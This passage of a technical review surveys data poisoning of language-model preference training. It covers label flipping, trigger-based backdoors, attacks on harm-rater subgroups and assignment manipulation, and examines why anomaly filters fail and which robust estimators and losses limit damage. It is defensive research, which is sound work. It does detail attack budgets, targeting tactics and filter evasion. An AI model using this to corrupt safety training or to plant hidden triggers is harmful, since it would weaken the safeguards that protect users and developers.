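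The rule works because the platform eventually learns the correct answer, for example from sensor records of a traffic jam. But no later measurement can establish whether a response was too harsh or whether a minority had good reason to find it offensive. The method could still apply to factual parts of safety rating, such as whether a described chemical reaction would work.

### Honest exaggeration and malicious control

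A person who exaggerates how much they want cautious medical answers is using their own vote tactically, and may have good reason to if developers have ignored their group before. An attacker who runs ten accounts or falsely claims to belong to the group can submit exactly the same ratings, but is taking influence that the rule was meant to give other people.

Under a strategyproof rule, a rater can't get a better result by lying than by telling the truth. But an attacker who really wants a permissive model can report that wish from all ten accounts, and the rule will count all ten. The guarantees in Kleine Buening and colleagues also apply to only one rater's false report at a time, so they don't cover a coordinated group. A median limits how far ten accounts can move a result, whether their reports are sincere or false.

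A developer who treats every extreme rating as an attack will remove not only tactical raters but also people who are sincerely very dissatisfied, whom a max-min objective was supposed to help.

### Does a small group have enough data?

The strongest reason to doubt that a small group has much power under a max-min objective is that its reward model may be too poor to guide training. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, the groups neared parity only once the minority's share reached about 20%. The algorithm can't learn a group's preferences well from few comparisons. The standard error bound grows as 1/√r, where r is the group's share of the comparisons, so the bound for a group with 5% of them is about 4.5 times that for the full dataset.

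The paper's own method, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's ratings to learn features the groups share, then fits only a few weights for each group. The table gives the minority's average score after training (higher is better). Training on the true scores gave 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for math problems.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Math, MaxMin-RLHF | Math, SharedRep-RLHF |
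| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared features helped most when the minority was small, but MaxMin-RLHF scored higher on math when the minority's share was 15% or 20%. Its math scores rose and fell unevenly, so 20% is a rough figure from one task rather than a general threshold.

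Another solution is to collect more ratings from small groups. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes a rule for dividing a fixed feedback budget. At its most egalitarian setting, the rule produces a max-min allocation. Brodkey and colleagues' method also needs more data as the smallest group's share falls.

None of these experiments includes an attacker, so we can only infer whether one would face the same limit. Consistent labels alone probably wouldn't remove it. Mukherjee and colleagues generated the minority's choices by always picking the response with the higher true score, so those labels were perfectly consistent, but the minority still did badly at low shares. An attacker trying to teach the model an equally complex set of preferences with the same number of comparisons should have similar trouble.

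But many attacks need much less. An honest group needs a reward model that works across all kinds of responses, while an attacker may want to change the scores on only one subject. False accounts can also submit more ratings than honest members do, unless the developer limits them. And where honest data is scarce, few comparisons contradict the false ones. The 20% figure therefore estimates the share an honest group needs to get good service, and treating it as the minimum share for an attack would be unsafe.

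Human raters are also less consistent than the simulated ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer might use such a filter to get a clearer signal from a small group, but false raters who label consistently would pass it. If the filter removed 20 of the 50 honest members in the earlier example, the ten false accounts would rise from 17% to 25% of the group.

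## What poisoning experiments on preference data have found

The max-min experiments had no attacker, but other researchers have deliberately corrupted preference pairs, trained language models on them and measured the damage. They needed to corrupt between 0.5% and about 25% of the data, and much of that variation depends on what the attacker can change. A rater usually supplies only the label. The attacks that needed the least corrupted data also altered prompts or responses, so their percentages don't directly apply to a false rater.

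Most of the experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which is popular in research partly because it is simple and stable. DPO trains the AI model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It also pools all the ratings and has no cost model or Lagrange multiplier for an attacker to exploit.

### Early attacks

RLHFPoison (2023) flips labels to make a model write longer answers, a harmless goal that is easy to measure. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, repeated the attack with DPO, flipping 5% of the labels. Answers became 25% to 44% longer on average with PKU-SafeRLHF, the Peking University dataset, and 55% to 163% longer with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Length is probably an easy target, because every pair gives some evidence about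 it. An attacker who wanted the model to give one kind of harmful advice would have far fewer relevant pairs.

Best-of-Venom (2024) adds new pairs, equal to 1–5% of the original data, so that the model mentions a chosen subject favorably or unfavorably. Its attacker writes responses, which most rating projects don't ask raters to do. Work from 2023 on poisoned harmlessness ratings needed about 3–4% of the data, according to Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*

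### How the effect grows with the poisoned share

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *POISONBENCH*. They altered 3% of HH-RLHF to make 22 open models mention a particular company or political subject whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Averaged over four subjects, mentions rose by 0.67 percentage points in the least affected model and by 81.90 in the most affected. The result also depended heavily on the subject. In Llama-2-7B, mentions rose by 4 points for one subject and by 96 for another, so the success rate of one attack is a poor guide to how the same model would respond to a different one.

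A second attack altered the prompts and reversed the labels in 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses separately for four qualities. When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty never fell by more than 12. Without the trigger, most of the models behaved almost exactly like models trained on clean data, so a developer who tested them on ordinary prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

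Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the effect grows roughly in a straight line. For one subject in Qwen-1.5-14B, their fit is

ln f = 182.4 · ε − 5.82

where f is the share of responses that mention the subject and ε is the share of poisoned pairs. Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the mentions by about six. With clean data, the formula gives 0.3%. It gives 0.36% when ε is 0.1%, then 1.8% at 1%, 11% at 2% and 71% at 3%.

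The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially, but its own formula predicts almost no effect below a poisoned share of 1% and a steep rise after that. The formula is only a rough description, however. For another model and subject, it predicts an impossible 189% at a poisoned share of 3%, and for a third combination it predicts about 6% where the main results show 65%.

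Nobody has tested whether harm ratings behave in the same way. If they do, an attacker would gain more than proportionally by concentrating its accounts in a small subgroup. Ten accounts are 1% of a pool of 1,000, which is on the flat part of the curve, but about 17% of a subgroup of 60, which is far beyond the steep part.

### Larger models are not safer

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to poisoning in these experiments. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average damage from the second attack rose with each increase in model size, from 16 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33 points at 32 billion. The larger of two Yi-1.5 models did slightly better under the first attack but slightly worse under the second.

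Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found a clearer trend with size across 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were harmful. In their regression, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.15 to a harmfulness score that runs from 0 to 1. Political bias also increased with size, as did hidden flaws in code, though the trend for code was not statistically significant. The Gemma-2 family showed the opposite pattern, and it's unclear whether its large models are unusually robust or its smallest one is unusually vulnerable.

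The study is indirect evidence about raters, because its models learned by copying example responses rather than from preference pairs, and it did not test label flipping. Still, larger models tend to learn more from each example, and there is no obvious reason this would be true only of honest examples.

### Flipping harm labels

Pathmanathan and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on the 42,537 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF. An attacker who could alter both prompts and labels needed to poison only 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, if they used a copy of the model trained on clean data to choose them. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting Llama 2 model at 3.42 out of 5 when the attacker's trigger was present, compared with 2.26 when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. An attacker choosing pairs at random needed to poison 4% of the data to reach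 the same level of harmfulness as the targeted attack.

That result took five passes through the training data. After two passes, the 212 chosen pairs had raised the rating only to 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model also made the attack more effective. Developers can therefore get some protection from using fewer passes and a stronger penalty, although both also limit what the model learns from honest raters. The best pairs for the attack also varied by model, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two.

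When attackers could only flip labels, they changed a much larger share of the data. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by the attacker, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random removes all their information about harm, so the chosen flips did roughly as much damage as discarding the harm ratings.

Pathmanathan and colleagues call a 25% budget impractical, which is true for a large pool. But the budget is 25% of the harm pairs, which are about a quarter of HH-RLHF, so it amounts to less than 7% of the whole dataset. The share of the whole pool an attacker needs is even smaller when few raters judge harm. In a pool of about 1,000 raters whose harm subgroup has 50 honest members, 17 false accounts would make up a quarter of the subgroup but only 1.7% of the pool. An attacker who couldn't choose its pairs would be closer to the random case and need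 about 50 accounts, or 5% of the pool. Both account estimates assume that all raters do the same amount of work and that one person rates each pair.

Flipping labels did more damage per label to a separate scoring model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs and measured how often they preferred the safer response on a standard test. Flipping a deliberately selected 0.5% of the labels, about 510 pairs, lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 92.3 to 83.1, and flipping 5% lowered it to 71.8. Flipping 5% at random left the score almost unchanged, at 92.8.

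The targeted attack also left the reward model's score on ordinary chat unchanged. A cruder method of choosing pairs cut that score from 89 to 58 at the 5% level, which a developer would notice. But the attacker in this experiment could inspect a trained reward model and flip any label in the dataset. A rater can do neither, and random assignment of items would bring the results of a real attack closer to the harmless end of this range.

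### Learning a false preference without acting on it

Shi and colleagues measured how a reward model ranks responses but did not train an AI model with it. One of the weakest results in the field shows how much that second step matters. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, replaced 10% of the preference pairs in a DPO run to try to make the model volunteer negative opinions about one subject. The success rate rose from 1% to 30% on Pythia-2.8B, but only from 1% to 7% on Qwen2.5-7B.

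The models had learned the false preference almost perfectly. Qwen gave the attacker's favored response the higher probability in 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before training and in 99.6% afterwards. But it seldom produced such responses to new prompts. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO trains on the relative probability of two responses. A model can satisfy a pair by lowering the probability of the rejected response, even if it remains unlikely to write the preferred one.

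They ran each model once, for a single pass through the data, so the exact rates may not replicate. When the same team poisoned 2% to 10% of a set of example responses for the model to copy, the attack succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. Poisoning preference pairs seems less effective than poisoning example responses, at least under DPO.

The effect of poisoning may not be as weak in constrained RLHF. The cost model scores new responses throughout training, so a false ranking can repeatedly influence what the AI model writes. Training could therefore amplify an error in the cost model instead of diluting it. Uncorrupted reward scores and the penalty for drift would still limit how far the model shifts, but no experiment has compared these effects.

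### Why anomaly filters fail

Most of the defenses in these studies work by detecting data that stands out. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters that work on images. One relies on poisoned examples separating from clean ones in the model's internal representations, but they did not, even when 5% of the data was poisoned. Another groups examples by their effect on training, but the only groups made up mainly of poisoned pairs contained one to five pairs each, so removing them would have achieved little.

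A third filter removes the pairs that the model fits worst, on the theory that false labels contradict the rest. Removing the worst-fitting 10% left most of the poisoned pairs in the data. Removing the best-fitting 10% instead eliminated about 60% of the poisoned pairs from the strongest attack, but few from the other attacks.

Wu and colleagues saw the same reversal in their copied-response experiments. They tested a filter that flags examples the model fits badly, scoring it on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.03 on one task and zero on the other two, where it ranked every clean example as more suspicious than every poisoned one. By the time the developer looked, the model had learned the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. Reversing the filter would have worked here, but a developer doesn't know in advance which attack they face. A second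 filter, for unusual wording, caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the others.

Dishonest raters should be even harder for such filters to catch. The prompts and responses they judge are ordinary, so a filter that examines the text cannot detect them. The only sign is a label that differs from the one honest raters would have given, and honest raters often disagree with each other too.

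Changing the training method helped a little. With Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, Fu and colleagues' attack cut the harmlessness score by 22.7 points under DPO and by 15.9 under IPO, a variant less prone to overfitting. The score still fell by 19.4 points under rDPO, a variant designed for noisy labels. Methods for noisy labels usually assume that errors are random, but the errors in this attack all point the same way. Estimators with guarantees against deliberate errors make different assumptions.

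Shi and colleagues also used their method to clean data. Removing the 4% of pairs that looked least consistent with safety raised the smaller reward model's score from 92.3 to 94.2, compared with 93.0 when they removed pairs at random. They used the original datasets, so we don't know how many deliberately flipped labels the method would find.

### How many flips a dataset can tolerate

Unlike filters, theory gives a defender a lower bound on the number of flips an attack needs to succeed. The argument is easiest to follow in the simplest form of DPO, where the model represents each response as a fixed list of features and learns one weight per feature.

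During training, each pair pushes the model's weights toward the features of the response the rater preferred. The push is weak if the model already agrees. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 90%, the push has a strength of 0.1, the gap between 90% and 100%. If someone flips the label, the model gives the new choice only 10%, so the push has a strength of 0.9 in the opposite direction. The flip therefore changes the push by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. The change would also be 1 if the model were undecided, because the push would have a strength of 0.5 in either direction.

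Flipping a preference label changes the training gradient, which is the sum of the pushes that each comparison gives the model, by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. The change equals β times the difference between the two responses' features, where β is the DPO setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting version. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove this in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and use it to count the flips an attack needs.

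Training settles where all the pushes cancel. To make it settle at a different model, for example one that gives harmful advice, the flips have to cancel the pull that honest training would exert at that point. If the features are scaled so that no response's list is longer than 1, a single flip contributes at most 2β. Therefore

number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

where G is the size of the pull. A developer can pick the model it most wants to avoid, add up the pushes of its trusted pairs at that model, and divide. If G is 30 and β is 0.1, nobody can produce that model with fewer than 150 flips, however well they choose them.

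The calculation also works in reverse. If a developer believes that at most 100 of its labels are false, then honest labels would have produced a model on which the actual data exerts a pull of no more than 100 · 2β. This rules out many models, even though the developer doesn't know which labels are false.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller β made poisoning easier, because the model could drift further. In the formula, a smaller β reduces the push from each flipped pair, but it reduces the push from honest pairs by the same factor.

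Adding honestly labeled pairs does help, because G is a sum over pairs. A dataset with twice as many similar pairs tolerates about twice as many flips. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) reaches a comparable result for attackers who add pairs instead of flipping labels. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the paper, the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the original dataset. So if a developer collects a tenth as many harm rankings as helpfulness rankings of similar quality, the harm rankings tolerate about a tenth as many flips.

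The bound is only the minimum number of flips needed. Each flip pushes the model in a direction set by an existing pair, and combining those directions into the one the attacker wants may take many more flips or be impossible. For large neural networks, a flip's effect does depend on the model's current state, so the figure becomes an estimate. Yang and colleagues show that a similar rule holds for simple reward models, which suggests that it would also apply to the ranking part of a simple cost model.

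Kusaka and colleagues studied how an attacker could produce the same reward model with fewer flipped labels. A reward model represents each response with a few thousand features, while a large dataset has tens of thousands of pairs. Many different sets of flips therefore have the same effect, and an attacker can search for the smallest. Starting from the 5% of pairs flipped by RLHFPoison, this search reduced the number of flips by 8–13% on PKU-SafeRLHF and by 20–30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about twice as large. It gave no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs.

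Part of the reduction in flips on HH-RLHF came from a weaker attack, which made one model's answers 27% longer instead of 55%. Published attacks therefore use somewhat more flips than a clever attacker would need, but less than a third more in these tests. Small harm datasets have a modest advantage here because they leave the attacker little room to reduce the number of flips.

The table compares the main results. "Chosen" means that the attacker picked which pairs to alter.

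| Study | What the attacker controls | Share changed | Models and training | Measured effect | Defense tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and colleagues, first attack | Prompts and responses | 3% | 22 models, DPO | Mentions of a subject up by 0.7 to 82 points | None |
| Fu and colleagues, second attack | Prompts and labels | 5% | 22 models, DPO | Helpfulness down by 21 to 58 points, honesty by up to 12 | Other training methods, tested on HH-RLHF, helped slightly |
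| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and labels, chosen | 0.5% of harm pairs | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Harm rated 3.4 out of 5, against 2.3 for random pairs | Anomaly filters mostly failed |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels only, chosen | 25% of harm pairs | Mistral 7B, DPO | Same as flipping 50% at random | None reported for this case |
| Shi and colleagues | Labels only, chosen | 0.5% and 5% of safety pairs | Reward model with 1 billion parameters | Safety score down from 92 to 83 and 72 | Cleaning, tested only on unpoisoned data |
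| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels only, chosen | 3.5–4.6%, reduced from 5% | 3 models, DPO | Answers 27% to 127% longer | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole pairs | 10% | 2 models, DPO | Success up from 1% to 30% and from 1% to 7% | Filters failed on copied responses |
| Bowen and colleagues | Responses to copy | 0.5–2% | 24 models, fine-tuning | Larger models usually learned more harm | None on the open models |

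### The missing experiment

All of these studies corrupt a share of a pooled dataset. Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as a rater, but they let it see every pair and flip any label, which a fake rater account could not do in practice.

Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) study individual raters in *Feedback Gerrymandering* and show that a safety model can shift without any false ratings. The attacker decides who rates each item, as a staffing firm's scheduler might, and knows how the raters judged earlier items. The attacker can't change any rater's workload, the number of ratings per item or the demographic mix of each item's raters.

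The researchers trained a small language model to flag unsafe chatbot responses, using three ratings from each of the 104 people in the smaller *DICES Dataset* pool. Steering which responses each person rated raised the share of flagged responses by 63 percentage points in one split of the data and by 5 in another. Switching between neutral assignments changed only about 5% of the model's decisions in the first split and almost none in the second, so chance doesn't explain the 63-point increase. In the larger DICES set, the increases were 9 and 6 points, and the 6-point increase could be due to chance.

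The best remedy tested was to fix half of the assignments with a rule that ignored past ratings, instead of letting the scheduler choose them. On a separate set of videos that people had rated for road hazards, this cut the gap between models steered up and models steered down from 7.0 to 2.8 points out of 100. Random assignment therefore also protects against a dishonest scheduler. Requiring each person to see a set mix of content helped with the videos but not with the chatbot responses.

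Research on constrained training has instead mostly examined whether a constraint can protect a model from bad data. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports that it can. When half the fine-tuning data was poisoned, its constrained method kept harmful responses at about the level of the original safety-trained model, while ordinary fine-tuning raised them well above it.

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that corrupts only the harm raters, or only one rater subgroup, and then measures the trained AI model's behavior. Pathmanathan and colleagues corrupted harm pairs and measured the trained model, but they had no helpfulness data to balance against the harm pairs and no cost model. Shi and colleagues corrupted a separate safety scorer, and Liu and colleagues steered assignments, but neither group went on to measure a trained model's behavior.

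The missing experiment would place the same number of false accounts first in the general pool and then in the harm subgroup, train the cost model and the AI model each time, and have trusted people judge the responses. It should include a version in which the accounts give false ratings on only one topic, since the 25% figure is for making a model harmful in general and a narrower aim may need much less. PKU-SafeRLHF already has separate harm rankings, and most of the results above came from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so a university group could afford to run the experiment.

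## Estimators that limit what a few raters can move

The filters in those experiments mostly failed to find the false labels. Robust statistical methods instead combine ratings so that no small set of them can move the result far, even if nobody identifies the false ones.

### Adding false raters one at a time

Suppose five honest raters score the harm in a response as 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and each false rater enters −100 to make the response look safe. The scale has no upper or lower limit in this example, so that breakdown is easy to see. The developer can combine the scores using the mean, the median (the middle score, or the average of the two middle ones) or a trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.

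| False raters added | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | −10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | −22.9 | −14 | 7 |
| 3 | −32.5 | −28.3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | −40 | −38.6 | 6 |
| 5 | −46 | −46.3 | −47 |

One false rater is enough to make the mean fail. The trimmed mean fails with two, because it drops only one of the two scores of −100. The median doesn't fail until false raters make up half of the group.

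An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of corrupted scores it tolerates before an attacker can move its output arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, and for a trimmed mean it equals the share dropped from each end. The median's breakdown point approaches one half in large groups. No method that treats all raters alike can do better, because when half the raters are corrupted, no one can tell from the scores which half is honest.

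Real harm scales are bounded, which limits how far false raters can move the mean. If the lowest possible score is 0, four false raters pull the mean down to 4.4 and the median to 6.

The breakdown point is also a poor guide when honest raters disagree about a response. If four honest raters score a response 9 and three score it 1, the median is 9. Two false raters, only 22% of the enlarged group, can bring it down to 1 by entering 0. By definition the median has not broken down, since some honest raters also gave a 1. The median algorithm for strategic raters has the same weakness, as does a majority vote on "safe" and "harmful" labels, which is a median of zeros and ones. The median therefore protects best where honest raters agree, but in Safe RLHF two raters disagreed about safety a third of the time.

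### Trimming raters instead of labels

In that example each rater gives one score, so dropping a score drops a rater. In a real dataset, the share of labels that are false can be very different from the share of raters who are false. Suppose 19 honest raters label 50 responses each and one false rater labels 450. The false rater is 5% of the raters but supplies 32% of the labels. A method that tolerates up to 10% false labels would fail. A method that combines each rater's labels into one contribution before trimming only has to tolerate 5% false contributions.

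Trimming label by label also discards evidence of a rater's overall pattern. One "safe" label on a borderline answer about stolen credit cards is unremarkable, but 40 from one account stand out. For a cost model, the developer could measure each rater's contribution as the total effect of their labels on the model's weights, then cap the size of that total or leave out the most extreme raters. None of the training methods described below does this, because they all work on single ratings or preference pairs.

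Contributions are comparable only if raters judged similar items, since a rater who happened to receive many harmful responses will look harsh. Assigning items randomly mostly fixes this problem, but it doesn't stop a person with ten accounts from making ten contributions.

### Items that few honest raters scored

The median's tolerance of one half applies to the people who rated a given item, not to the whole pool. In the smaller release of BeaverTails, one person labeled each pair, so the median is that person's label. In the running example, ten of the 60 accounts in the harm subgroup are false. If three of the 60, drawn at random, rate each item, false accounts are the majority on about 7% of items.

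*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for cases such as content moderation, where there are far more items than anyone can score. It replaces the breakdown point with Lipschitz resilience, which means that deleting everything one rater submitted changes the final score of any item by at most a fixed amount L. F false raters can therefore move a score by at most F · L, even on an item that no honest person rated. The paper proves that neither the mean nor the median has this property for any L.

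Their replacement is the quadratically regularized median, which is the value z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θ|

where the sum runs over the raters' scores θ. Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. Each rater pulls z toward their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is, and the squared term pulls z back toward zero with a force of z/L. The forces balance at

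z = L · (number of raters above z − number of raters below z)

unless z comes to rest on one of the scores first.

If L = 0.1, a single rater can move the result by at most 0.1. When five honest raters all give a response a score of 1, the result is only 0.5, and it takes ten of them to reach 1. Additional honest raters make the result harder to move. With 30 honest scores of 1, an attacker needs more than 20 false scores of 0 to move it at all.

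This protection also limits small honest groups. Suppose only five members of a minority recognize a phrase as an insult, and nobody else rates it. The estimator gives the phrase half the score they submitted, just as it would for five false accounts. If the threshold for "harmful" is 0.6, neither group can reach it.

The meaning of zero on the scale also matters. If zero means harmless, every response with few ratings looks harmless, and warnings from small groups disappear first. A developer could shift the scale so that zero means harmful, and a response would then count as harmful until enough raters had cleared it. That would make the model harder to loosen, but it would also make the model refuse by default on obscure subjects.

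Some raters score harshly and others generously. Mehestan, the full algorithm in Allouah and colleagues' paper, first puts their scores on a common scale by comparing raters who scored the same items. An attacker could manipulate this step too, so each part of the algorithm runs with a limit of L/7 to keep the total within L. With L = 0.1, the last step therefore needs 70 unanimous raters to reach a score of 1.

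Allouah and colleagues also prove that Mehestan recovers the raters' shared preferences, if they all agree and their ratings overlap enough, once the number of raters per item exceeds

(8/L) · (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

For L = 0.1, that is 80 raters per item with two possible scores and 1,280 with five evenly spaced scores. Among the harm datasets mentioned so far, only the *DICES Dataset* pools have at least 80 raters per item, and none comes close to 1,280.

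The algorithm did much better than this in simulations with 150 raters and 300 items. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and it helped when a bloc of false raters submitted identical random scores for every item. But a safety constraint depends on the absolute level of the scores, and the simulations measured the correlation between the output and the true scores, which doesn't change if all the output scores shrink toward zero.

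### Guarantees for RLHF on corrupted data

After combining the scores for each item, the developer fits a model to all of them. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how much an attacker can damage the trained result. The attacker inspects the preference pairs and alters a share ε of them in any way, such as by flipping labels or changing the responses themselves.

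The developer fits the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood, which goes like this:

1. Fit a reward model to the data.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε of pairs that it fits best.
3. Refit the model to those pairs, and repeat until the fit stops improving.

This resembles the filter that failed against Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacks, but its guarantee doesn't depend on finding the false pairs. If the reward model is a weighted sum of known features and the data is varied enough, any false pairs that survive the trimming can't shift the weights far. The argument doesn't apply to a large neural network, which can often fit false pairs while still fitting the honest ones.

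The requirement that the data be varied enough is called the coverage assumption, and the strength of the guarantee depends on it. If only a few pairs contain responses that differ in how cautious their medical advice is, those pairs determine how much weight the model gives caution, and an attacker can concentrate on them. Uniform coverage requires the data to vary by at least ξ in every direction, and the reward lost to corruption is then roughly proportional to ε/ξ. If the data only has to cover the behavior of a good model, the loss grows as √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on the exact assumption. At an ε of 1%, √ε is 10% and ε^(1/4) is 32%, so with weak coverage the loss can be large even when corruption is rare.

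*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal et al., 2026) extends this to several interacting agents, each with its own preference labels. The rates remain ε under uniform coverage and √ε under a weaker assumption, but both are multiplied by the number of agents. Computing the full equilibrium is intractable in both cases, but a reasonably fast algorithm can achieve the √ε guarantee for a less demanding kind of equilibrium.

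These formulas use the corrupted share of the data that trains the model in question, which for a cost model is the share inside the harm subgroup. With an overall ε of 1% and a group share r of 5%, false raters supply up to 16.8% of the subgroup's data. An error proportional to ε is then about 17 times as large as it would be in the whole pool, and one proportional to √ε is about four times as large. If r is 1%, false raters can supply more than half of the subgroup's data, and Nika and colleagues' assumptions no longer hold.

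In fact, the guarantee under uniform coverage stops applying much earlier, because Mandal and colleagues require ξ to be at least 5ε. If the features are scaled so that each response's feature vector has length at most 1, two responses can differ by at most 2, so the average squared difference is at most 4. That total is split across d features, so ξ can't exceed 4/d. The guarantee can therefore cover a reward model with at most 80 features at a corruption rate of 1%, and at most four at 16.8%. A model with 4,000 features would qualify only if fewer than about 0.02% of the pairs were false.

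So the theorem doesn't certify any reward model that a developer would use, and the paper includes only preliminary simulations in a grid world. The theorem does suggest that collecting more varied pairs reduces the damage from the same number of false ones.

### Attackers who adapt during training

Both papers assume that the attacker alters a finished dataset. If developers keep collecting ratings, an attacker can watch the model change and respond. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) compute a certificate for this case, which is an upper limit on the average long-run damage that any strategy could do if the attacker controls a share ε of the incoming data. They assume the attacker chooses each move based on the model's current state.

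A running average of harm scores shows the kind of defense they use. Each new score z updates the estimate θ by the rule

θ_new = (1 − η − ησ) · θ + η · z

where η sets the speed of learning and σ the strength of a pull toward zero. Suppose honest scores average 8 and 5% of incoming scores are false zeros. Without the pull, the estimate settles at about 7.6 instead of 8, a shift of 0.4. With σ = 0.25, it settles at 6.1 instead of 6.4, a shift of 0.32. The attack has lost a fifth of its effect, and so have the honest raters. The regularized median makes the same bargain.

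Bose and colleagues chose η and σ for classifiers by minimizing ordinary error plus a multiple of the certificate. They computed certificates for corruption rates of 1% to 5%, and on image data three attacks always did less damage than the certified limit. They also trained reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset of chatbot responses scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Poor settings left these models open to attack, and better settings lowered the certified damage.

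The tests used linear reward models built on features from BERT, an older language model, and the certificates have not yet been extended to deep networks. The simulated attackers tried to raise the error across the whole dataset. The mathematics also allows for an attacker with a narrower target, such as one topic, but the tests didn't include one.

### Training losses for noisy labels

Other researchers have tried to make DPO itself robust by changing its loss. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) separates methods that prepare for a shift in the data from methods that assume a specific pattern of errors, such as labels flipped at a known rate. The rDPO method, which helped only slightly in Fu and colleagues' tests, assumes a known rate. Its loss for each pair is

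[(1 − ε) · ℓ(label) − ε · ℓ(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the errors cancel out on average.

They don't cancel if an attacker chose the flips. Under rDPO, flipping a label changes a pair's push on the model by 1/(1 − 2ε) instead of 1. When ε is 30%, that is 2.5, so the method makes each of the attacker's flips stronger. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the formula with a plus sign and without the division, which turns it into a form of label smoothing. That version reduces a flip's effect to 0.4, but it reduces an honest label's effect by the same factor.

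Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested several losses against deliberate attacks. They used 160,000 pairs from a Reddit-derived dataset and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. One attack flipped labels at random, another flipped the pairs with the largest possible effect, and a targeted attack chose flips to steer the model toward roughly the opposite of what it had learned from honest data. The table shows the KL divergence between each model and one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, where zero means no difference.

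| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Targeted flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming plus a pull toward the starting model | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

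rDPO was the best method by a wide margin against random flips, but it was the worst against targeted flips, where it did worse than no defense. Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly, so it can fail in the same way as Wu and colleagues' filter once the model has begun to learn the false labels.

The paper's own trimming method removes the pairs where a flipped label could have the most effect, as many as the attacker could have flipped. A flip's possible effect depends on how much the two responses differ, which the developer can calculate without knowing whether the label is false. The method worked very well against an attacker who flipped exactly those pairs. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, and only 42% of them were among the pairs removed.

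Adding a pull toward the starting model reduced the targeted damage from 0.335 to 0.118. Most of that reduction came from the pull, since ordinary DPO with the same pull reached 0.130. WDPO, which is designed to handle shifts in the data, did slightly better still. But even without an attack, WDPO and the pull each moved the model further from the clean result than randomly flipping 30% of the labels moved ordinary DPO.

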